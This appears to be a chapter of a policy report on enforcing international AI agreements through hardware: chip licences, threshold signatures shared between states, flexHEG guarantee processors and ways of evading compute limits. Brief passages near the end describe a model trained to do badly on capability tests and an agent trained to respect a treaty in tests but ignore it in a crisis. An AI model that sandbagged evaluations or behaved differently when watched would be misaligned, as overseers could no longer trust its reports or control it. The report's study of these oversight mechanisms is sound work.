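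Recent attacks on commercial hardware illustrate the difficulty. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on the protected areas that Intel and AMD build into server processors to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. A hobbyist could carry it out with physical access to the server and less than $1,000 worth of second-hand equipment. The researchers extracted the secret keys that fully updated machines use to prove they are genuine. They could then pass the security check for Nvidia's protected computing while running work on the AI chip without that protection.

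Two earlier attacks in 2025, called Wiretap and Battering RAM, had affected an older generation of Intel servers. Intel (2025) responded to the new findings by repeating that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both companies designed these features for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre, where guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the machines. That physical security would not protect the chips in an AI agreement, because the attacker would control it.

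The 2025 attacks threaten the signed reports that a regulator would use to confirm that chips had installed the new firmware and used up their old licences. A state that could fake these reports could keep some chips on the old firmware, or stockpile licences, while appearing to comply. The attacks would not let anyone forge a licence, because the issuer's private key is never on the server.

Another weakness of the firmware design is that each chip has only one licence check. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat it, although they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The later design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would instead spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would check for its own licence and do a minor but necessary task, such as directing data to the right part of the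 chip. If its licence ran out, the block would stop doing that task and the chip would produce wrong results. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks would store only public keys, so the chip would hold no secret to steal. Their allowance would start at zero each time the chip was switched on, so a stolen chip would be useless when plugged back in. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. But Petrie was mainly concerned with a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion. A government openly unlocking its own chips is a harder case, and the paper treats preventing it as a more ambitious goal.

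The issuer's private key would still need protection. Anyone who stole it could produce unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring more than one party to sign.

### Who issues the licence

If a manufacturer issues the licences, they are mainly a commercial matter. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but that they could distribute licences a regulator had approved. A national regulator could use the system to control companies, thieves and smugglers. But a government that signs licences for its own chips has not bound itself, since it can always sign another. A licence can work as a commitment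 device only if it requires a signature that the state cannot supply or compel.

If the state got that signature from a rival, the rival could stop a large part of the state's AI industry by not renewing licences. This could also stop chips that run hospitals or banks and have no connection with the agreement. The rival might withhold renewals during a trade dispute, or demand a concession for each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards this as the main obstacle to remote disablement. It says research could deliver the technology, but calls the political prospects speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone else that much leverage.

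A joint body would spread the power more widely. Petrie and colleagues describe possible rules under which a licence would need signatures from any one government in a group, a majority, or all of them. Accepting any one signature protects owners from a hostile issuer but lets each government license itself. Requiring all the signatures binds every state and gives each a veto.

States would also want to know that a joint body, or one of its members, was not secretly issuing extra licences. An owner can prove that a licence exists by showing it, but it is harder to prove that nobody has issued one. Such proof would let other states be confident that a chip was idle even if they could not inspect it.

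Changing the issuer would not make the firmware design independent, because the manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. Nvidia, or an American government able to compel it, could sign a version with a different key or no licence check at all. Because the United States could free its own chips this way, China would have good reason to doubt the agreement. Petrie's later design avoids the problem by building the public keys permanently into the circuits. However, the states could not replace those keys during the life of the chip, even if they no longer trusted the institution that held the private keys.

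A baseline ruleset of uses allowed without a licence would limit the issuer's power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could include running particular models with approved safeguards. Most chips that only answered users' questions might then never need a licence, and a refusal to issue one would mainly affect the development of new models. However, these permissions would be permanent, so if the states approved a model that later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could reliably correct the mistake.

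Licences could also support inspection. CNAS proposes withholding them from users who refuse legally required verification. In an agreement between states, a government that turned inspectors away would lose the use of its chips when its current licences expired, even if the other governments could not agree on how to punish it.

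## Training runs that need several governments' signatures

An expiring licence limits how long a chip can run, but not what it computes in that time. If each large training run needed its own approval, governments could refuse one project and leave ordinary work alone. Citing nuclear locks as a precedent, Sastry and colleagues sketched a scheme in which chips would start a large workload only after every designated party had signed it. This would make it harder for one reckless developer to endanger everyone else.

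They suggest signers for a domestic scheme, which would restrain a company but not its government. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) applies the idea between states. The countries that make the most advanced chips would join a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could build the signature check into every chip they produced. Under a related proposal in the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), governments would jointly approve the rules that chips enforce, rather than individual runs.

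### Splitting a key so that no state holds it

The most direct method is to store each government's public key in the chip and have the chip check a separate signature from each government. Alternatively, the governments can split a single private key among themselves so that none of them holds all of it. The mathematics for this goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (1979) by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, but many lines pass through any one point.

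Suppose any two of three states, A, B and C, should be able to recover a secret number, 12. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Someone picks a random slope, say 10, and draws the line *y* = 12 + 10*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. State A receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 22 and leaves a remainder of 5. State B receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 32 and leaves 15. State C receives the height at *x* = 3, which is 42 and leaves 8.

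If A and B combine their shares, they find the slope by subtraction, 15 − 5 = 10. Going back one step from A's point then gives the secret, 5 − 10 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. A and C are two steps apart and their shares differ by 3, so twice the slope must equal 3 modulo 17. The slope is again 10, because 20 is 3 modulo 17. A alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope would have given A its share of 5, so all 17 remain equally likely. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits, and a rule that requires more than two states uses a curve instead of a line.

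Once A and B pool their shares, though, both know the key, and either could sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures solve this problem by having each state use its share to compute a partial signature, then combining the partial signatures into a complete one. In a toy version, the signature is the key multiplied by the message, again modulo 17. If the message is 3, the full key, 12, would give 36, which is 2 modulo 17. A computes 5 × 3 = 15, and B computes 15 × 3 = 45, which is 11 modulo 17. Doubling A's result and subtracting B's gives 19, which is also 2 modulo 17. They have produced the correct signature without either of them calculating the key.

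The toy version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by the message to find the key. Real schemes do a similar calculation with functions that are practically impossible to reverse. Threshold signing is already common in cryptocurrency systems, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

Someone still had to choose the number 12, and rival states would not trust that person to forget it. Instead, each state can draw its own random line and send each of the others their point on it. Each state then adds up the points it holds, and the totals lie on a new line that nobody has seen.

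The number of signatures required is a political choice. Under a two-of-three rule, the United States and an ally could approve a run over China's objection. An agreement between two rivals therefore has to require both signatures, a cryptographic version of the Thor arrangement. If every member had to sign, a single lost key could block every large run.

### The internet's root key

The root key of the internet's domain name system has been under shared control since 2010 and is a well-known example of the arrangement. The system translates names into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures that starts from this single key protects it against forgery. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

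About four times a year, ICANN holds a filmed ceremony to sign the working keys for the following months. It assigns seven volunteers from various countries to each site, and at least three of them must open the deposit boxes holding the smartcards that activate the signing device. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a backup, and any five of them can restore it.

The ceremonies have continued despite some mishaps. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony by several days. At the next one, during the pandemic, volunteers who could not travel sent in their keys, and ICANN signed nine months of material rather than three. A scheme for AI would also need to tolerate delays and absent keyholders.

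This is good evidence that people in different countries can share control of a key for many years, but weaker evidence that rival governments could. The volunteers do not represent states, they all want the system to work, and they approve a routine list rather than a disputed request. Both sites are in the United States, and the smartcards stay there. The procedure protects the key from a dishonest insider, but would do little to stop the American government from seizing everything it needed.

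### From request to execution

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is below the 10^24 limit in the running example, but within the range where the draft treaty requires approval. With 2,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the run would take almost nine days.

The company first prepares a declaration that lists the program, the starting weights, the training data, the chips, the maximum number of operations and an end date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check compliance, suggests that declarations should also specify where in the chips' memory the weights and data will be. The company then calculates a hash from these files, a short number that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character in any file would produce a different hash.

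Each government examines as much of the declaration as the agreement allows and, if satisfied, signs the hash and the limits on the run. A coordinator combines the partial signatures into a permit. Nobody has to trust the coordinator, which can delay a permit but cannot forge one.

At the data centre, each chip checks the permit against the public key stored inside it. It confirms that its identity is on the list and that the files it has loaded match the hash. It then starts work and stops when it has used its quota of 3 × 10^20 operations. Long training runs often crash and resume from a saved copy, so the quota must carry over from one attempt to the next. Otherwise the company could get a second run by reporting a failure.

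Much of this is still a design. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these counters are for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, which makes them a poor defence against a determined owner. No one has yet built even a working prototype of a meter that could resist such an owner.

The governments in this example hold permission for a training run in escrow until they agree to release it. They could instead hold shares of a key to a model's encrypted weights, as members of an international project might. Refusing permission can prevent a model from being made, and each permission covers only one run. Key shares let governments control a model that already exists, but only if nobody has an unencrypted copy.

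### Large runs made of small ones

Governments could not review every job on every chip, so small workloads would have to start without a signature. In the draft treaty, the approval requirement begins at 10^22 FLOP. A developer could divide a forbidden run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP into just over 200 stages, each slightly below that threshold. If each stage started from the previous stage's weights, the final model would be much the same as one trained in a single run.

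To detect a large training run split into stages, chips could attach a signed running total of computation to the weights and update it at each stage. The developer might remove the total and present the weights as new. A strict rule would require the governments' signatures for any weights of unknown origin, but this would also affect the many researchers who adapt models published by others.

A developer can also split a training run across several sites. If one cloud provider refuses the work, the developer can spread it across others, each of which sees only its own part. Sastry and colleagues warn that better methods of training with little communication between sites would make splitting easier. Limits on the connections between chips would help prevent it, though they could also slow legitimate work.

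Software can look for undeclared training in patterns of power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against developers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when training is spread across providers. Even without cheating, a 5% error rate on 10,000 harmless jobs would produce 500 false alarms.

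### Whether the chips run what the governments signed

A matching hash proves that a chip loaded the declared files, but not that it will use only those files. A program could fetch more instructions while running, or treat part of its training data as instructions. The signers would have to insist on programs that cannot do either, and have some way to check.

AI chips that can prove which program they are running have existed in experimental form for some years. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a Graphcore chip modified to do this, to encrypt code and data, and to support training by several parties. In tests on a development board, the additions slowed standard training by less than 5%. This suggests that slower training need not be the main obstacle, although a single board is much simpler than a cluster of thousands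 of chips.

A cheater could mix compliant and noncompliant chips in a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the noncompliant chips could exchange data without recording it, or how a noncompliant general-purpose processor could send unrecorded instructions to a compliant AI chip. Each compliant chip's report would be accurate but incomplete, and together the reports would give a false picture of the run.

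The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, had a similar gap. It encrypted telephone calls but gave investigators a way to listen. The government split each chip's secret key into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held one, and an office of the Treasury Department held the other. Investigators with legal authority could recover the key only by obtaining both parts.

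At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to find the key for that call. The receiving chip worked only if the block's 16-bit checksum was valid. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, and the search took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment he tested. The user then had the chip's strong encryption without having to break the split key, and investigators had a meaningless block instead of the data they needed to use that key.

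Modern signatures are far too long to guess in this way, but Clipper's political problems would be harder to avoid. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch of one government, so splitting the keys between them did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not check it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that the US government could unlock, and other encryption was available. Few people outside the government bought the devices, and by 1996 the project had effectively failed.

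### Judging a run without seeing its secrets

A government that cannot tell what it is approving will either sign blindly or refuse. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between measuring the amount of computation, identifying the type of workload, and checking details such as whether the training data contain dangerous material. The amount of computation reveals the least, but even that can be sensitive because, as Sastry and colleagues note, it could show rivals how much they would have to invest to match a model.

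Arms-control researchers developed "information barriers" for nuclear warheads, which let inspectors check whether a warhead meets an agreed description without seeing its design. A similar check on a training run might give a government only a yes-or-no answer. One way to do this is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a company might prove that its training data contained nothing from an agreed list of dangerous genetic sequences without handing over the data.

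These methods are still extremely slow for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that a fairly small language model takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) when run on a leading system for computing on data that several parties keep secret from one another. Doing the work inside a protected area of a chip adds less than 7% overhead, but everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is a serious drawback when the parties are the United States and China and the chips come from Nvidia.

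*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run such checks without exposing the underlying information. It considers verification of AI work in data centres possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Companies could prepare before any agreement exists. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for verification between parties that distrust each other, suggests that they publish hashes of their training records so that they cannot alter the records undetected later.

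None of these checks can show what a model will be able to do, which even its developers often learn only after training it. Governments could respond by signing a run in stages, testing the partly trained model before approving each new stage. But each signer would then have repeated chances to demand concessions, and a company that had already spent most of its budget would find it hard to refuse.

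### When a signature scheme breaks

The arrangement works only if nobody can forge a signature. For most signature schemes, confidence in this comes from years of failed attempts to find a mathematical shortcut, but AI systems are now finding some of the shortcuts that people missed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a private key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use. If it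 had been built into AI chips, its designers would have badly overestimated how long it would last.

A more serious disclosure followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. Even so, both companies now plan to replace their own systems sooner, in the first half of 2027. They have not published their methods.

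Such weaknesses are a particular concern for AI agreements, because the companies best placed to find them are based in the states that the agreements would bind. A state that secretly discovered one could forge permits for all its chips at once without opening their casings, even if every government had kept its private key safe. The other governments might not notice.

A signature scheme is easy to replace in ordinary software but can be impossible to replace in a chip. The NSA (2026), which protects sensitive US government systems, warned on 2 December that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult to change after purchase and that owners may have to replace the equipment. Petrie's design has this problem because it uses thousands of security blocks with permanent public keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes each block as one that would use ECDSA, a signature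 method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

One remedy is to require signatures from two schemes with unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. In November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) recommended such combinations in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, along with systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly. The group was responding to a different Anthropic result, a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is currently estimated to need more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest versions of those standards, so it is not a practical threat, but the group expects it to improve.

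Chips would need spare memory and processing power for such changes. An ECDSA signature is typically 64 bytes, while the smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, is 2,420. The states may also have to give up threshold signing. The toy example worked because the signature was a simple multiple of the key, and some of the newer schemes are much harder to divide. The states could avoid that difficulty if chips checked a separate signature from each government, and each government could then choose its own scheme.

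Replacing cryptographic keys or schemes takes time even when everyone wants it. ICANN first changed the internet's root key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because some of the computers that had to trust the new key did not seem ready. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the American government has moved its own deadline for quantum-resistant cryptography from 2035 to 2030. States that depended on chip permits would probably want to agree on an emergency procedure in advance, including which runs could continue while they replaced the scheme. They would need to sign the replacement order with a scheme that was still sound, since anyone who could forge the order could install their own keys.

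## Chips that enforce jointly agreed rules

Governments could agree on a rule once and have the chips apply it. If they instead had to sign every large training run, they would have to examine each one and could quarrel over it. The most developed proposal for chips that apply an agreed rule is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in a 2025 study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. It is "flexible" because the governments could change the rule after the chips were in use.

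### The processor and the casing

A flexHEG device adds two parts to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable computer that monitors the chip's work and can block it. The secure enclosure is a sealed casing around the chip and the processor.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a design in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. Other states would then have less need to trust the chip's internal design, which its maker usually keeps secret. The network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre, is a promising place for the guarantee processor because an outside company could replace the card without redesigning the chip. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier. To check that the AI chip did the declared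 calculations, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to match one of the chip's 192 arithmetic units.

The casing is a harder engineering problem. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the casing has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians cannot repair a chip in a casing that destroys its contents when opened, so designers might have to seal spare chips inside each casing.

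In early 2025 only four products on sale had the highest rating under the American standard for such casings, and they protected small security processors that run much cooler than AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably break even the best of today's casings, but they find it hard to estimate the cost of each break-in.

### Adding up the operations behind a model

Enforcing a rule such as the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP requires counting the computation done by every chip involved. Each guarantee processor would therefore attach a signed receipt to the data it sent out, showing how much computation had gone into producing that data. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model. The guarantee processors would add these up to get 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the receipt that leaves the data centre might show only that the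 model took less than 10^24. Other governments would then learn only that the developer had kept to the limit.

Simple addition overcounts operations when chips pass results back and forth, as they do constantly in training. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, counting its own operations twice.

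Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a list with a separate operation count for every chip that has contributed, and to send the whole list with the data. The receiving processor compares that list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. In the example, the first chip's list would then show 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for the second chip. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange anyway.

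A developer could still cheat by splitting a large run into small ones and disguising the results of each as ordinary training data for the next. The receipts allow two responses. An auditor could inspect the data, confirm that people had produced them, and sign their hash. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could accept unexplained data only if their hash had been on record for some months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting from disguised results would need about 30 months to reach 10^27.

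Receipts could also help to show that a data centre had not hosted a hidden training run. If the work recorded in its receipts, plus its idle time, adds up to the centre's full capacity, none was left for such a run. This method does not cover chips elsewhere.

### Three ways to use the same device

States could use these devices purely for verification. The guarantee processor would issue receipts but block nothing. A state could always decline to show its receipts, though refusing would make the others suspicious. The casing would only have to reveal tampering.

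A state can go further with a binding commitment, which locks its own chips for a fixed period. Other states can check that the lock is in place but gain no power over the chips. The casing now has to disable the chip when someone breaks in.

Neither of two rivals would want to lock its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rivals take turns, locking a portion each time. If each had 100,000 chips and locked 10,000 per turn, neither would ever have locked over 10,000 more chips than the other. The main weakness of a binding commitment is that it ends on a known date. A state that intended to resume a forbidden project could prepare for that date without breaking its promise.

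Under a joint ruleset, every participating chip enforces the same rules, and only the states' joint signatures can change them. A government that regretted the agreement could not remove the restrictions on its chips just by waiting until a set date. This form of commitment is the closest to a self-enforcing treaty, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests, based on a simple model, that verification alone would often be more stable.

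### How the states would change the rules

The rules need regular updates because engineers will find faults in the software and a FLOP limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic design in which a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign a new version of the rules before it takes effect. Their public keys are installed in each guarantee processor at the factory. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version in time, a majority can extend the old one.

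Each version of the rules has to expire because a state could otherwise delay installing a stricter one. If it waited until its rivals had installed the new version, only its chips could still do what the new rules prohibited.

Requiring every approver's signature protects each approver from rules that target it. If two of three blocs could change the rules, they might slow down the type of chip that the third mainly used, or threaten to do so until it shared its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, while smaller states might share one. But vetoes also let the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are, because nothing passes without its consent.

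The number of signatures required could vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a completely new version might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. The states could then lower a FLOP limit, for example, without reopening the whole agreement. An update could also change the list of approvers.

In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who devised the original concept, wanted much faster changes, with chips accepting new rules about every ten minutes so that governments could use them to respond to an AI emergency. He also wanted the approvers to be able to change their own voting rule, so that one government could start the system alone and later share control with others without anyone making new chips. Such speed is difficult to combine with unanimous approval by rival states, which would probably need far longer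 than ten minutes to study a new rule.

### When three blocs disagree

The hardest part of this design is the rule for extending an old version. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other countries. The current version sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and expires on 31 March.

If an extension needs all three signatures, any one bloc can use its refusal to coerce the others. It can veto every new version, refuse to extend the old one, and let every chip lock on 1 April unless the others give in to some demand. This threat is less believable because the bloc's own chips would lock too. But a bloc that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could let everyone else's lock and keep using its own.

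If a single signature is enough, no bloc can cause a shutdown alone, but any bloc can cheat. Suppose that in February all three agree to lower the limit to 10^23 FLOP. One of them signs the new version in public, then secretly signs an extension of the old one and loads it onto chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips would still allow runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, because they cannot detect that a newer version exists.

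If two of the three blocs must sign, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown or quietly keep the old rules for themselves, but no bloc can do either alone.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can force a shutdown | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one bloc | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| One | Only all three together | Any one bloc |

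In general, if an extension needs *m* signatures out of *n*, then *m* blocs can cheat together, and *n* − *m* + 1 blocs can block an extension. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With three blocs, the best compromise is to require two signatures, so that either abuse takes two blocs. With only two blocs, one of the abuses will always take just one bloc. An agreement between just the United States and China would therefore let either country shut down the system alone or let either country cheat alone, unless they brought in a third signer or found a technical remedy.

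One such remedy is for chips to report which version they are running and to block any return to an earlier one. This would expose cheating in known data centres, but a state could move some of its chips to a secret site and claim they had gone missing in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has yet worked out this second idea in detail.

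Some governments might see the power to force a shutdown as a benefit, since AI development could then continue only with every bloc's consent. A state that was falling behind could use it to slow the leaders or get a share of their technology. This would be more acceptable if the threat of shutdown applied only to chips used for research.

A software flaw that unlocked large numbers of chips at once would be more dangerous than any of these disputes. The state that discovered it could exploit it and refuse to sign any change that would free its rivals' chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that this possibility alone might make a joint ruleset unacceptable to key states. Dalrymple is more optimistic about the software, because an American military research project in the 2010s produced programs that engineers could mathematically prove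 were free of exploitable bugs. He is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

### Permanent permissions and rules that only loosen

A baseline ruleset would make a lapse less damaging, because chips whose rules had expired would fall back on it instead of locking completely. If it covered most everyday uses of AI, the states might not need a way to extend old versions of the rules. They might also accept majority voting, because a state that disliked a new rule could stay on the baseline. However, staying on the baseline would probably not satisfy a major power for long, because it would keep that state out of leading AI research.

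The states would have to set the baseline carefully before the first chips left the factory, because they could not reliably correct it later. It would need to allow enough to soften the effects of a lapse, but not so much that the agreement restrained very little.

States could also agree that the rules may only become looser. The simplest way to ensure this is to make updates optional, since owners would then install only those that give them more freedom. They would have no reason to fear that a later version would force their chips to report on them.

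Such a one-way rule might suit the aftermath of a serious AI accident, when governments agreed that the danger was real but not on how far it extended. They could begin by banning every large computation on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. At first the new chips might be used only to run approved models for users, and research could move to them later. But because updates are optional, owners would not have to install repairs, and states could not tighten a FLOP limit that had become too loose.

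Dalrymple's original plan included a more general version that let the states permanently rule out certain kinds of future rule, such as any that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this version is probably infeasible in early devices. Engineers would need to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, and then write permanent software with no serious mistakes.

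### What a chip cannot judge

A guarantee processor can count operations, but it cannot detect how people will use the results or who will ultimately benefit from them. Petrie and colleagues give the example of software that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Other rules fail because nobody can yet state them precisely enough for a chip to check, such as a rule that a model must be "safe". The chips could instead require automated tests during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. But a developer might train the model to do badly on those tests, and detecting this without revealing the developer's secrets is an unsolved problem.

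A developer could get around even a simple FLOP limit by building one large system from several smaller models, each specialising in certain questions, and sending each question to the most suitable model. If the developer trained the models separately, each could stay below the limit, and the chips would have no obvious way of detecting that the models belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so a somewhat lower limit might compensate. Regulators could also look for groups of suspiciously similar training runs, but they would need developers to report basic facts about their projects.

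The original concept was a chip that would need no supervision, so governments would not even have to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues gave this up as unrealistic for early versions. They suggest that chips enforce the few rules that engineers can define precisely, while inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies deal with the rest. The chips would also need occasional inspections, because nobody could be sure that their casings had resisted every attack.

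### Cost, time and the state of prototypes

The research would be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that the individual parts would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining them. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. The programme would end with a mature prototype that worked in realistic conditions, and industry would then take over.

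Running costs are less certain. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI companies would ordinarily accept an increase of 1% or 2%, or 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported the project. They calculate that encrypting the fast links between chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says nobody has published an answer to the larger question of how much chips would slow down if all their data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

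Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment would take two to four years if engineers can add the devices to existing chips, and 3.7 to 7.9 years if manufacturers have to build them into new ones. The longer estimate allows one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too slow for leading AI work. It would increase if chips improved more slowly, because the older ones would stay useful for longer.

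They wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks unachievable. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an earlier prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but measuring power is only one of many functions a complete device would need. They estimate that a serious effort starting at the end of 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2034.

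Companies have made progress on some of the parts. In early 2025, Nvidia's technology for keeping customers' data secret did not yet work across several servers. In January 2026, the company announced a system that encrypts all the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors in a single rack, according to VentureBeat. A flexHEG cluster would need such encrypted links, but Nvidia's system protects customers' data and does not enforce rules against the owner of the chips.

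Some researchers think states should not wait for such devices. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, recommends attaching simple recorders to the network cables of existing data centres and later checking random samples of the recorded data. States could install the recorders in weeks or months using mostly ordinary components. The recorders could help expose a forbidden training run but could not stop one, so they would support verification without enforcing a binding commitment or a joint ruleset.

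### Putting the rule in the AI agent

Treaty-Following AI, a proposal by legal scholars, would place the rule in an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, instead of in the chip. A state's agents would normally do what the government asked, but before acting they would consider whether the action would breach a particular treaty, and refuse if it would.

The scheme could work as a commitment device if governments came to depend on such agents. If a government tried to break a treaty secretly, the agents running its laboratories, logistics or cyber operations would not help. It would have to use people or other software, which would take longer and might be easier to notice. Unlike a guarantee processor, an agent could also consider purpose and context. If asked to find security flaws in a foreign power station, it might recognise from its other instructions that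 the government was planning an attack. The treaty could also cover any subject, whereas a chip can enforce only rules about computation.

All of this depends on reliable alignment, meaning that the agent follows the treaty even in situations its developers never tested. The agent might misread the text or accept a false claim that an exception applied. Its government might have trained it to respect the treaty in tests and ignore it in a crisis. Two states could also disagree in good faith about what a clause meant, and each could train its agents to follow its own reading.

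Even a perfectly reliable agent would not bind a government, because the government would have the weights and could retrain the agent or run a different one that ignored the treaty. Other states would therefore need proof of which model was running and how its developers had trained it. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG chips could show that a particular model was running with its safeguards in place. The chips might also show that developers had trained the model to follow a particular set of written principles, though how to do this without exposing the developers' secrets is still an open question. Treaty-following agents would then complement the locks on chips but not replace them.

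## A computing centre that no state controls alone

Chip locks leave each government in charge of its own data centres, where its engineers can try to defeat the locks. Governments could instead move the most dangerous AI work to facilities they own jointly, and agree not to do it anywhere else. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

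### The Baruch Plan

The proposal grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department in March 1946. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop a country from diverting plutonium from its power reactors to bombs. They recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

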